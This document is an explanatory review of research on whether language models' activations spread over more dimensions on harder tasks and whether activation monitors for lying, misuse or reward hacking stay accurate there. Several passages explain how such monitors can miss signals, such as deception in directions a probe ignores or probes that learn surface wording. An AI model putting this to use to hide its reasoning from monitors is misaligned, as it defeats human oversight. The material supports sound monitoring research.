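# Do language models' internal representations grow more complex on harder tasks, and do activation monitors still work there?

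## What is measured, and what an activation monitor does

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. It takes the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text, called activations, and outputs a score for some property of what the model is doing, such as lying, helping with a harmful request or cheating on a task. These monitors need little compute. Most are built on the assumption that the property corresponds to one direction, or a few, in the space of activations, and that the direction stays the same from one task to the next. Researchers have begun to measure how activations change as tasks get harder. If they grow more complex, a direction that works on easy tasks may be the wrong one on hard tasks.

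This matters most for work that people cannot check themselves, such as every step of an agent that works for days. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research among the high-stakes settings for autonomous agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to monitor such agents, which is to have a second language model review their actions, their chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), or both. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

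One reason to monitor activations is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one such method, using probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

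In this research, a "harder" task can mean one that people rate as more difficult, one that takes more steps to solve, one with a longer input, or one that the model gets wrong more often. These measures can conflict. For example, a trivial question about a very long document is hard by input length but may be easy by error rate.

### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, and that vector is the activation, or hidden state. Layers work by addition. In the notation of Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, the vector $h_l$ that enters layer $l$ leaves it as

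$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_l$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Its width is 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, both mid-sized open models. A response of 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore leaves 32,000 such vectors, and whoever builds a monitor has to decide which of them to use.

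The simplest monitor is a linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe, here for harmful requests. The training data are 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set in which harmless and harmful prompts share the same alarming words, so that a question about killing a Python process sits beside one about killing a person. For each prompt Tsatsos records the residual-stream vector after one layer, averages it over the last eight tokens, and rescales every coordinate to a common spread. A logistic regression then finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that best divide the two classes. From then on the monitor's score for a new activation $x$ is

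$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

and the monitor raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The boundary between "flag" and "no flag" is flat, and two classes of activations are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them. A low-rank probe works the same way with a few directions instead of one.

The score changes only when $x$ moves along $w$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to $w$, and moving $x$ along any of them leaves the score unchanged. A hard task can therefore change activations a lot without affecting the score. For the same reason, a sign of deception that appears only in those directions doesn't change the score.

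Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can score well on it and still fail in practice. If every score rises by the same amount on hard tasks, for honest and dishonest responses alike, the AUROC among hard tasks stays the same, but a threshold set on easy tasks could flag nearly everything. A change in the tone of the inputs can have a similar effect. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign prompts from another benchmark.

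A sparse autoencoder takes a different route to a monitor. It is a learned dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually many more of them than the activation has coordinates, together with an encoder that rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0, \text{ most of them zero.}$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. It needs no labels for lying or misuse. Afterwards, people or another model describe each entry based on the texts that activate it. A dictionary monitor raises a flag when an entry with a worrying description activates, or it feeds the active entries to a small classifier.

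Unlike a probe on the raw activation, this monitor misses the remainder $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The size of this remainder on unfamiliar activations varies a good deal. Tsatsos describes an experiment in which Kissane and colleagues applied dictionaries from base models to the chat versions of the same models. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary kept 98.85% of the chat model's next-word performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

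### Counting dimensions

Claims that representations "grow more complex" are mostly claims about their number of dimensions, which is measured in four different ways. Three of these measures use the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions called the principal components. Del Giudice (2020) says such a measure should give the number of perpendicular dimensions, all with equal variance, that would be equivalent to the data. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, any sensible measure gives a value close to ten. The measures differ in how they count dimensions when the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal.

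Effective dimension sets a quota. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, define it as the smallest number of principal components that together hold a share $\rho$ of the variance, often 95%:

$$d_\rho = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \ge \rho\Big\}.$$

They prove that a flat spectrum, with all $d$ eigenvalues equal, gives the highest possible value, which is $\rho d$ rounded up.

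The participation ratio weights each direction by its own share of the variance, so that weak directions barely register:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this measure equals N, the N largest components typically account for 70% to 80% of the variance. The measure therefore counts dominant directions, and it is usually well below an effective dimension at 95%.

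Effective rank uses entropy. Turn the eigenvalues into shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and compute

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The definition comes from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007), which applies it to the singular values of any matrix. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, and *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses this version. The singular values of the raw table of activations are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so using them can give a very different result.

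The three measures can differ considerably, but for eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1 they all give a dimension between three and four. The eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares sum to 30, so the participation ratio is 100/30, or 3.3. Their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.28, so the effective rank is e^1.28, or 3.6. The first three components hold only 90% of the variance, so the effective dimension at 95% is 4.

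Now suppose one eigenvalue is 90 and a hundred others are 0.1 each. They sum to 100 and their squares sum to 8,101, so the participation ratio is 1.2. But the effective dimension is 51, because the large component holds only 90% of the variance and it takes fifty of the small ones, at 0.1% each, to reach 95%.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Effective dimension at 90% | Effective dimension at 95% |
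|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 90, then a hundred of 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 51 |

If the upper row came from easy tasks and the lower row from hard ones, a researcher using the participation ratio would report that representations are simpler on hard tasks, while one using the effective dimension at 95% would report a twelvefold growth in complexity. Both calculations would be correct. The effective dimension also depends on the quota, and at 90% the lower spectrum has only one dimension. Computing the effective rank of the lower spectrum from the raw table of activations instead of the covariance matrix would change it from 2.2 to 59.

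None of these counts depends on how far apart the points lie, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves them unchanged. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked each of 15 language models for 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics, and turned each answer into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. Within each model's answers, those about time were the most tightly bunched, since most of them compare time to a river. Yet when the topics were ranked from least to most diverse, time came eleventh on effective rank and twelfth on participation ratio, because the small differences that remained pointed in many directions. These vectors were embeddings of finished texts, not activations, but the arithmetic is the same. A rise in dimension can therefore mean either that the model's representations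 have become more complex or that their one large source of variation has shrunk.

The fourth measure, intrinsic dimension, allows for curved shapes. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the minimal number of variables that capture the essential structure of the data. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal eigenvalues and so a participation ratio of 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them, and the intrinsic dimension is 1. The usual estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. With $\mu_i = r_2/r_1$ for point $i$, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

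$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}.$$

In a space of many dimensions, the volume around a point grows so fast with distance that the point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. If the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10.

These estimates can be wrong in either direction. TwoNN's were much too high in Chun and colleagues' tests on noisy synthetic data, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that they are far too low when the true dimension is large. The paper also points out that nearly every layer in common use is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot add dimensions, so the true intrinsic dimension can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next.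 Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers, so the estimators are not tracking intrinsic dimension there. The theorem is about changes between layers, so it does not rule out comparing easy and hard inputs at one layer. But a biased estimator can no longer be defended in the usual way, by assuming that the bias cancels out in comparisons.

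### One vector, one path, or a cloud of inputs

Dimension is a property of a set of activations, and studies choose different sets. Some look at a single vector, such as the activation at the last token of a question. One vector has no covariance, so none of the four measures applies. Researchers can instead measure how unevenly the vector's length is spread over its coordinates, using top-k energy, the share of squared length in the largest k% of coordinates. Top-k energy depends on the coordinate axes, whereas the eigenvalues of the covariance stay the same if the whole space rotates.

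Other studies follow the path of one response, which is the sequence of activations at one layer as the model writes. Masoomi and colleagues treat a chain of thought as such a path and compute the effective dimension of its points. A third group of studies collects one activation from each of many inputs, forming a cloud of points.

The same model's activations can look simple when measured along the path of each response but complex when measured as a cloud across responses, or the reverse. If each response moves within only five directions but every problem has its own five, each path is simple while the cloud spans many directions. If every response instead wanders through the same fifty directions and ends near the same place, the paths are complex but the cloud of final activations is compact. For a monitor that applies one fixed direction to all inputs, variation between inputs matters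 more, though the path also matters if the monitor scores every token of a response.

These choices can greatly change how measured dimension varies across layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that estimated intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six models it examined. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio of sentences in Llama 3 also peaks there. Zhang and colleagues, who used a nearest-neighbour estimator as the first paper did, found that dimension falls in the middle layers. But they pooled activations from successive steps of written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so their estimate mixes variation within each solution with variation between problems.

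The number of vectors matters as well. As *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes, the covariance matrix of $N$ activations has rank at most $N-1$, so an answer of 20 tokens cannot have an effective dimension above 19. Below that ceiling the effect is gradual. For the participation ratio Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}},$$

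for $P$ inputs and $Q$ coordinates, assuming independent samples and fairly uniform vector lengths. With a true value of 100 and 4,096 coordinates, 50 inputs give about 33 and 500 inputs give about 82. Their own estimator corrects most of this. The tokens of one response are not independent samples, so the formula does not carry over exactly to paths, but the direction of the bias is the same. Harder problems tend to draw longer answers. A study that compares long paths with short ones will therefore tend to find more dimensions on hard problems even if nothing else differs.

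### How a probe can fail on a hard task

If a probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 on easy tasks to 0.6 on hard ones, the drop has three possible explanations, and each requires a different fix.

The model may never have computed the property that the monitor is meant to detect. If the model cannot tell whether a step in a long proof is valid, its activations do not contain the answer, so no classifier can extract it. This matters for a monitor for false statements, which would miss the error, but not for a monitor for lying, because a model that does not know its statement is false is not lying.

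The property may also be present but not linearly readable. For example, in two coordinates, dishonest responses might lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and honest ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the coordinates is 1 for every dishonest response and −1 for every honest one, but no straight line separates the two classes. A classifier with a curved boundary would separate them.

The remaining explanation is that the property is linearly readable along another direction. In that case, a linear probe trained on the hard tasks succeeds where the old one fails. The direction can turn by different amounts, and Tsatsos's measurements suggest that a moderate turn has little effect on the old probe's performance. That experiment kept the task the same but changed the model, applying probes from four base models to the chat models and reasoning models built on them. The direction from safe to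 unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but on XSTest the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. By trigonometry, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new direction should keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, and none at 90°. For the reasoning models, $\cos\theta$ was 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation. Only experiments with harder tasks can settle whether such tasks turn the direction by 20° or by 80°.

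When a probe has learned the wrong feature in training, its failures look much like those caused by a change in the direction the model uses to represent a concept. Tsatsos cites work by Wang and colleagues on probes for malicious inputs that relied on phrasing and trigger words. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of input. If easy lies share a vocabulary that hard lies lack, a probe that learned the vocabulary will fail on the hard lies even if the model's direction for lying, assuming it has one, is the same for both.

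Retraining helps distinguish these cases. If a new linear probe trained on the hard tasks works, the activations contain the information in linear form. If only a nonlinear classifier works, they probably don't, though a powerful classifier may be computing the property from other information in the activation. If neither works, the model may not have computed the property, or the training set may have been too small. These tests all require labelled hard examples, which overseers have few of.

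How well a probe works also depends on the property it is meant to detect, so no single level of complexity makes activations easy or hard to monitor in general. In the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues' estimates of dimension were lowest, probes got better at identifying an abstract pattern, such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat", even on words they had not been trained on. Probes for the identity of the visible word got worse in the same layers.

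### The argument under test

The worry about activation monitors can be written as an argument with three premises.

1. As tasks get harder, a model's activations spread over more dimensions.
2. With that spread, the property a monitor looks for no longer lies along the few directions it had on easy tasks.
3. Monitors use a few fixed directions, fitted mostly to tasks that are easy enough for people to label.

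If all three hold, monitors become less accurate as tasks get harder, and they lose the most accuracy on tasks where nobody can check the model's work by hand.

The third premise largely describes current practice, and developers could change it wherever they can get labels for hard tasks, for instance by planting the lies themselves. The weak step in the argument is between the other two premises, because new dimensions perpendicular to $w$ don't change the score. They can even help, since a linear classifier can draw more distinctions among points that occupy more dimensions. Neuroscientists have used this result to explain recordings from monkeys. For example, a linear classifier can separate the honest and dishonest points above if the model adds a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two.

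Monitors could also fail on harder tasks even if the representations do not grow more complex. The direction a monitor reads can turn by 80° while the dimension of the space stays the same, so the monitor fails without a change in any of the four measures. A study that reports only dimensions is therefore evidence about whether representations grow more complex, but not about whether monitors stay accurate. Testing the monitors requires measuring the AUROC of one fixed monitor on easy and hard versions of a task, and comparing it with the AUROC of a new probe trained on the hard version.

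## Reasoning on MATH-500: harder problems spread over more dimensions

Masoomi and colleagues tested the first premise, that activations spread over more dimensions as tasks get harder, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems with difficulty levels from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). They gave 43 level 1 problems and 43 level 5 problems, covering all seven of the benchmark's subjects, to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each model was told to think step by step and answered every problem three times, with some randomness in its choice of words and a limit of 1,200 tokens, for a total of 258 responses per model.

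For every token of a response, they recorded the activation at one layer, three quarters of the way through the network, so each response becomes a path of points. They computed the effective dimension at 95% from the covariance of the points on each path, then averaged it over the three responses to each problem.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Effective dimension, easy | Effective dimension, hard | AUROC, hard against easy |
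|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64% | 12% | 133 | 186 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 billion | 85% | 17% | 127 | 206 | 0.94 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 48% | 155 | 285 | 0.96 |

The AUROC comes from a classifier whose only inputs were the effective dimensions at quotas of 90%, 95% and 99%. Each problem's score came from a classifier trained on the other 85. Layers about 50% and 89% of the way through the model gave nearly the same AUROC, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

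Failure alone is unlikely to explain why the paths of hard problems are more complex. The two smaller models fail most of the hard problems, but the 7B model solves almost half of them and shows the widest gap. Their theorem about flat spectra doesn't explain the result either. They acknowledge that it leaves open why a hard problem would flatten a trained model's spectrum.

### Longer answers leave room for more dimensions

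There is a duller explanation. A path of $n$ points spans at most $n-1$ dimensions, and hard problems usually draw longer answers.

Pure noise shows how large this effect can be. If each token's activation were random, independent of the others and with the same variance in every direction, the activations would be almost perpendicular to one another in a space of thousands of dimensions. The variance would therefore spread almost evenly over all $n-1$ available components. A response of 200 tokens has 199 components, and it takes about 190 of them to reach 95% of the variance, so its effective dimension is about 190. For a response of 400 tokens, the effective dimension is about 380. (In 3,584 dimensions, the width of the 7B model, the eigenvalues are not quite equal and both figures are a few per cent lower.) The noise is the same in both cases, so the effective dimension doubles only because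 the response is twice as long.

Length should matter less for real activations than for noise, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Still, the hard responses do seem to have been longer. On the 7B model, 16% of them reached the 1,200-token limit, while none of the easy ones did.

Masoomi and colleagues ran two checks, but neither equalises response length. When they dropped every response that hit the limit, the gaps between hard and easy problems stayed large, at 53, 76 and 119 dimensions from the smallest model to the largest. But a hard response that stops by itself can still have 1,000 tokens where an easy one has 200. They also computed the effective dimension from only the first 20% of each response, and the AUROC was still 0.91 to 0.95. However, 20% of a longer response is still longer. If the activations were random noise, the first fifth of a 200-token response would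 have an effective dimension of about 38, and the first fifth of a 400-token response about 76.

They held length fixed only when predicting whether an answer would be correct, using the first 64, 128 or 200 tokens of every response. The same check on effective dimension would be easy, since 252 of the 7B model's 258 responses reach 200 tokens. It would also help to know how well response length alone separates the hard problems from the easy ones. Without either number, we can't tell from the table how much of the growth comes from difficulty itself.

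### Correcting for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) did correct for length in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They also used more problems: 500 programming problems, 500 from MATH (the larger dataset that contains MATH-500) and 500 logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Their eleven models include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest model in the previous experiment. Six are reasoning models, trained further to write long chains of thought, and the other five are ordinary chat models for comparison.

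Their yardstick for difficulty was how often models fail. They had 32 models attempt every problem and fitted a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which gives each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$ and each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ such that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

On MATH, this difficulty measure has a rank correlation of 0.42 with the levels from 1 to 5, so the two agree only loosely.

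They recorded every tenth token of the solution and computed the effective dimension at 90% for each path. Then, for each model and layer, they fitted a line that predicts a problem's dimension $d_i$ from the average length $N_i$ of the model's solutions to it:

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the dimension that length does not predict. If harder problems produce more complex paths at a given length, $\varepsilon_i$ should rise with difficulty. The table gives the median rank correlation with difficulty for each group of models.

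| Task | Models | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| Programming | Chat | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| SAT puzzles | Reasoning | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| SAT puzzles | Chat | +0.07 | −0.26 |

Length accounts for most of the apparent growth in dimension on the programming problems and all of it on the SAT puzzles. For chat models, the kind Masoomi and colleagues tested, no positive relationship between difficulty and dimension remains in either domain after controlling for length. On MATH, the results are mixed in both groups of models.

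Correcting for length can even reverse a finding. Gjølbye and colleagues also measured directness, the straight-line distance between the first and last points of a path divided by the distance travelled along it. In reasoning models, the paths of harder programming problems looked much less direct before the correction (a correlation of −0.73) but were more direct after it (+0.41). The size of the second correlation is uncertain, because two other ways of correcting for length gave quite different results for directness.

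The correction may also remove too much. It removes the effect of length from the dimension but not from the difficulty score, which pulls the corrected correlation toward zero whenever harder problems get longer answers. For example, if difficulty and length had a correlation of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 at equal length would show up as about 0.18. A model may also write more on a hard problem because it tries three approaches instead of one. Those extra approaches are arguably part of what makes the reasoning more complex, and the correction removes their effect along with that of length.

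Which of these explanations is right matters for a monitor that scores one token at a time. If responses to hard problems are only longer, their activations come from the same region as those for easy problems, and a probe should score each activation about as reliably as before. It would be more worrying if harder problems produced activations in new directions even when the responses were the same length. The evidence for this is weak, with a small positive correlation for reasoning models on programming problems and no consistent pattern on mathematics.

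### Many weak directions, a few strong ones

The participation ratio, which counts dominant directions, rose much less than the effective dimension between easy and hard MATH-500 problems. From the smallest model to the largest, the increases were 2.5, 4.1 and 5.4 in participation ratio, and 52, 79 and 129 in effective dimension at 95%. Most of the added components must therefore each hold very little variance.

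The smaller rise may also be more trustworthy. A path with a true participation ratio of 20 in 3,584 dimensions would measure 18.1 with 200 tokens and 18.9 with 400, by Chun and colleagues' approximation. Doubling the length would therefore add less than one, so sample size alone would not explain a rise of 5.4. This argument is rough because tokens are not independent samples. Masoomi and colleagues also report only the differences in participation ratio, not the values themselves, and length would matter more at higher values.

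The number of dimensions looks smaller still when the measure allows for curves. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded the last token's activation at each step of generation, as Masoomi and colleagues did, but estimated intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points. In many models this estimate settled below ten in the later layers. The two results are compatible, because a path can have few dimensions locally and still wind through hundreds of perpendicular directions, as a long piece of string can fill a box. A linear probe has a flat boundary and cannot follow these bends, so the larger count better describes the space in which the probe has to work. Low intrinsic dimension is not a sign of good reasoning, since Ma and colleagues found that models with more compressed paths did not consistently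 score better on reasoning benchmarks.

These figures don't apply to other quantities with similar names. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports the opposite trend for the single activation at the end of a prompt, which is sparser on harder tasks. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) count the parameters a model has to adjust to learn a task, which is not a property of activations.

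### What a simple classifier can still read

Masoomi and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a response would end in the correct answer, which should be difficult if hard problems scrambled the activations. They projected each path onto 15 principal components fitted to the training problems and summarised it with seven features: its average position, spread, first point, last point, average velocity, average speed and variation in speed. They then tested a logistic regression on unseen problems, using only the first 20% of each response. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models in order of size.

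The fixed-length check does apply here. With exactly 64 tokens from every response, the AUROC was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, so the classifier was not simply measuring length. The path features also outperformed perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model's own output probabilities. On the 7B model's complete responses, the path features reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.55 for perplexity.

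But half of these problems are very easy and half are very hard, so a classifier can predict correctness well by recognising difficulty alone. On the 7B model, two thirds of the correct responses come from easy problems and 93% of the wrong ones from hard problems. A classifier given only each problem's difficulty, easy or hard, would score the average of those two shares, an AUROC of 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the 0.5B model and 0.84 for the 1.5B model. The actual classifier reached only 0.77 on the 1.5B model from the first 20%, but it beat this baseline by 0.08 to 0.10 on the other two. Masoomi and colleagues do not report how well the classifier separates right from wrong answers among the hard problems alone, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

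A second experiment supports this reading. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) predicted correctness on GSM8K, whose school problems are not split into two such extreme groups. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and recorded the activation just before each label. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of only about 0.63 from the first steps, but up to 0.87 from the last steps before the answer. Length explains little of this, since the number of steps alone gave 0.65, and resampling to balance length left the late-step result at 0.85. So when the problems are more alike, most of the signal about correctness appears late, and the strong early signal on MATH-500 is probably due in large part to the gap between level 1 and level 5.

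Sun and colleagues also found that each step number has its own region of activation space, and that a linear probe can tell the regions apart. The probe identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and in the chat version of the model it came close to that for steps 3 to 5 in the deeper layers. This may be one reason why longer solutions have more dominant directions, since a solution with eight steps passes through more regions than one with three. However, the centres of eight regions span at most seven dimensions. That is on the scale of the rise in participation ratio, but far too few to account for 129 extra components.

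The step probes held up well on harder problems. After training on GSM8K, they identified the first two steps of MATH-500 solutions almost perfectly, and accuracy fell gradually to 85% by step 5. The correctness classifier did worse, dropping from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500. It fell even further, to 0.60, on GSM8K problems when the prompt no longer imposed the step format, so a change of format can do at least as much damage as a change in difficulty. How well a probe transfers also depends on what it predicts, since the same change of task left the model's directions for identifying the step mostly intact but made those for predicting correctness much less useful.

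### Properties that lie in the movement

Most probes read activations at fixed positions and ignore how those activations change between steps. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, give a reason to think this misses information. They had GPT-5 construct 30 abstract logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite them on 20 topics and in four languages, so that the same logic appears in very different words. They fed the texts to Qwen and Llama models and averaged the final-layer activations within each step.

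In Qwen3-0.6B, the positions of the steps mostly reflected language. Their average cosine similarity was 0.85 for texts in the same language and 0.26 for texts with the same logic. The differences between one step and the next were more similar for texts with the same logic (0.17) than for texts in the same language (0.08). The gap was wider for curvature, a measure of how sharply the path bends, at 0.53 for shared logic and 0.13 for shared language. Shuffling the steps almost eliminated the similarity in differences and curvature, while the similarity in position remained.

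This suggests that a monitor for flawed reasoning might benefit from using changes between steps, as the most accurate of Sun and colleagues' correctness classifiers did. It doesn't prove that a probe on single activations would fail to detect the logic, because a property can contribute little to overall similarity and still be linearly readable along one direction. Zhou and colleagues also didn't vary difficulty or have the models solve anything.

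A change in the shape of a path could disturb the directions that probes use. Gjølbye and colleagues tested something close to this on a 7B reasoning model. They trained a linear probe to predict a problem's difficulty from the activations, removed the direction it found, and repeated this with new probes until almost no linear information about difficulty was left. That took three rounds on programming problems and six on MATH. The length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on programming and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 on MATH. This was partly to be expected, since a handful of directions out of 3,584 usually contributes little to distances between points. Still, the directions that carried the readable information were almost unrelated to the overall shape of the path, so a change in that shape is not by itself evidence that a probe has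 stopped working.

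## The final hidden state: harder questions concentrate on fewer coordinates

The last layer's vector at the last token of the prompt determines the first word of a model's answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues) found that this vector becomes sparser as questions get harder, which seems like the opposite of activations spreading over more dimensions.

A vector is sparse in their sense if a small share of its coordinates holds most of its squared length. Their main measure is top-k energy. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $T_k$ be the k% of coordinates with the largest absolute values. Then

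$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

For example, the squares of the ten coordinates (6, −4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) add up to 64. The largest tenth is the 6, so the top-10% energy is 36/64, or 56%. The top-20% energy also counts the −4, so it is 52/64, or 81%. If all ten coordinates were equal, the top-10% energy would be 10%. A more realistic baseline is a long vector of normally distributed noise, which has a top-10% energy of about 44% and a top-5% energy of about 28%.

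They also report the ℓ1 norm, which is based on the absolute values of the coordinates. It falls when a vector of fixed length becomes more concentrated, but also when the whole vector shrinks. They compute "effective rank" by applying the entropy formula to the squared coordinates of a single vector, so it differs from the effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues.

### Four ways to make a question harder

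Jin and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models on MATH-500, whose problems are rated by difficulty. In all three models, top-10% energy rose from level 1 to level 5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation with accuracy across the levels was −0.915 for top-10% energy and 0.897 for the ℓ1 norm. Both correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each is computed from only five points. With so few points, a correlation of −0.915 has a p-value of about 0.03. Averaging dozens of problems per level also hides most of the variation between problems with the same rating.

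The trend is weak for individual problems in DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty ratings. The correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for only 2% of the variance in the larger model and 7% in the smaller one. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the sparser vector 54% of the time in the larger model and 59% in the smaller one.

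To make multiple-choice questions harder without changing the questions themselves, the researchers added five or ten wrong options to those in MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question in 14 subjects. They created the new options by altering existing ones, for instance by flipping a sign or changing a unit. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final hidden-state vectors became sparser with each increase in options in nearly every subject. Averages for four other models showed the same trend.

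They also put a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training before the question. For example, one passage states that an equation equates 9 expressions, and the question asks how many expressions an equation equates. Compared with truthful passages, the contradicting passages raised the top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-3B by 0.0102, or about one percentage point, and the top-5% energy by 0.0114. The p-values, which are below 2 × 10⁻²⁹, are evidence that the difference is consistent across many questions, but they don't measure its size. Models with up to about 70 billion parameters shifted in the same direction.

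The last kind of difficulty was length. LongReason, a reading benchmark, places the same question in background texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer texts produced sparser vectors in the final layers but made little difference in the middle layers. The trend also varied by layer on DeepMath, reversing at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was −0.09.

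Length may explain some of the other results too. Extra answer options lengthen the prompt, and harder mathematics problems probably take more words to state. The contradicting passages are about as long as the truthful ones, so the one-point difference between them is probably the cleanest estimate of the effect.

### Difficult or merely strange

Jin and colleagues treat all four kinds of difficulty as distance from the training data. In one of their smaller experiments, the strangeness of the input mattered far more than its difficulty. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside and changed only the text before the question.

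| Text before the question | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|
| A related fact (bananas are white inside) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| An unrelated fact (the capital of Canada) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| A false statement (bananas are green inside) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| A stray word ("Promotion") | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Compared with the related fact, the stray word raised top-10% energy by 15 percentage points and the false statement about a similar fruit raised it by only 2, even though the false statement should be more misleading and the stray word hardly makes the question more difficult. The prompt with the stray word is also the shortest of the four, so length can't be the only reason these vectors are sparser.

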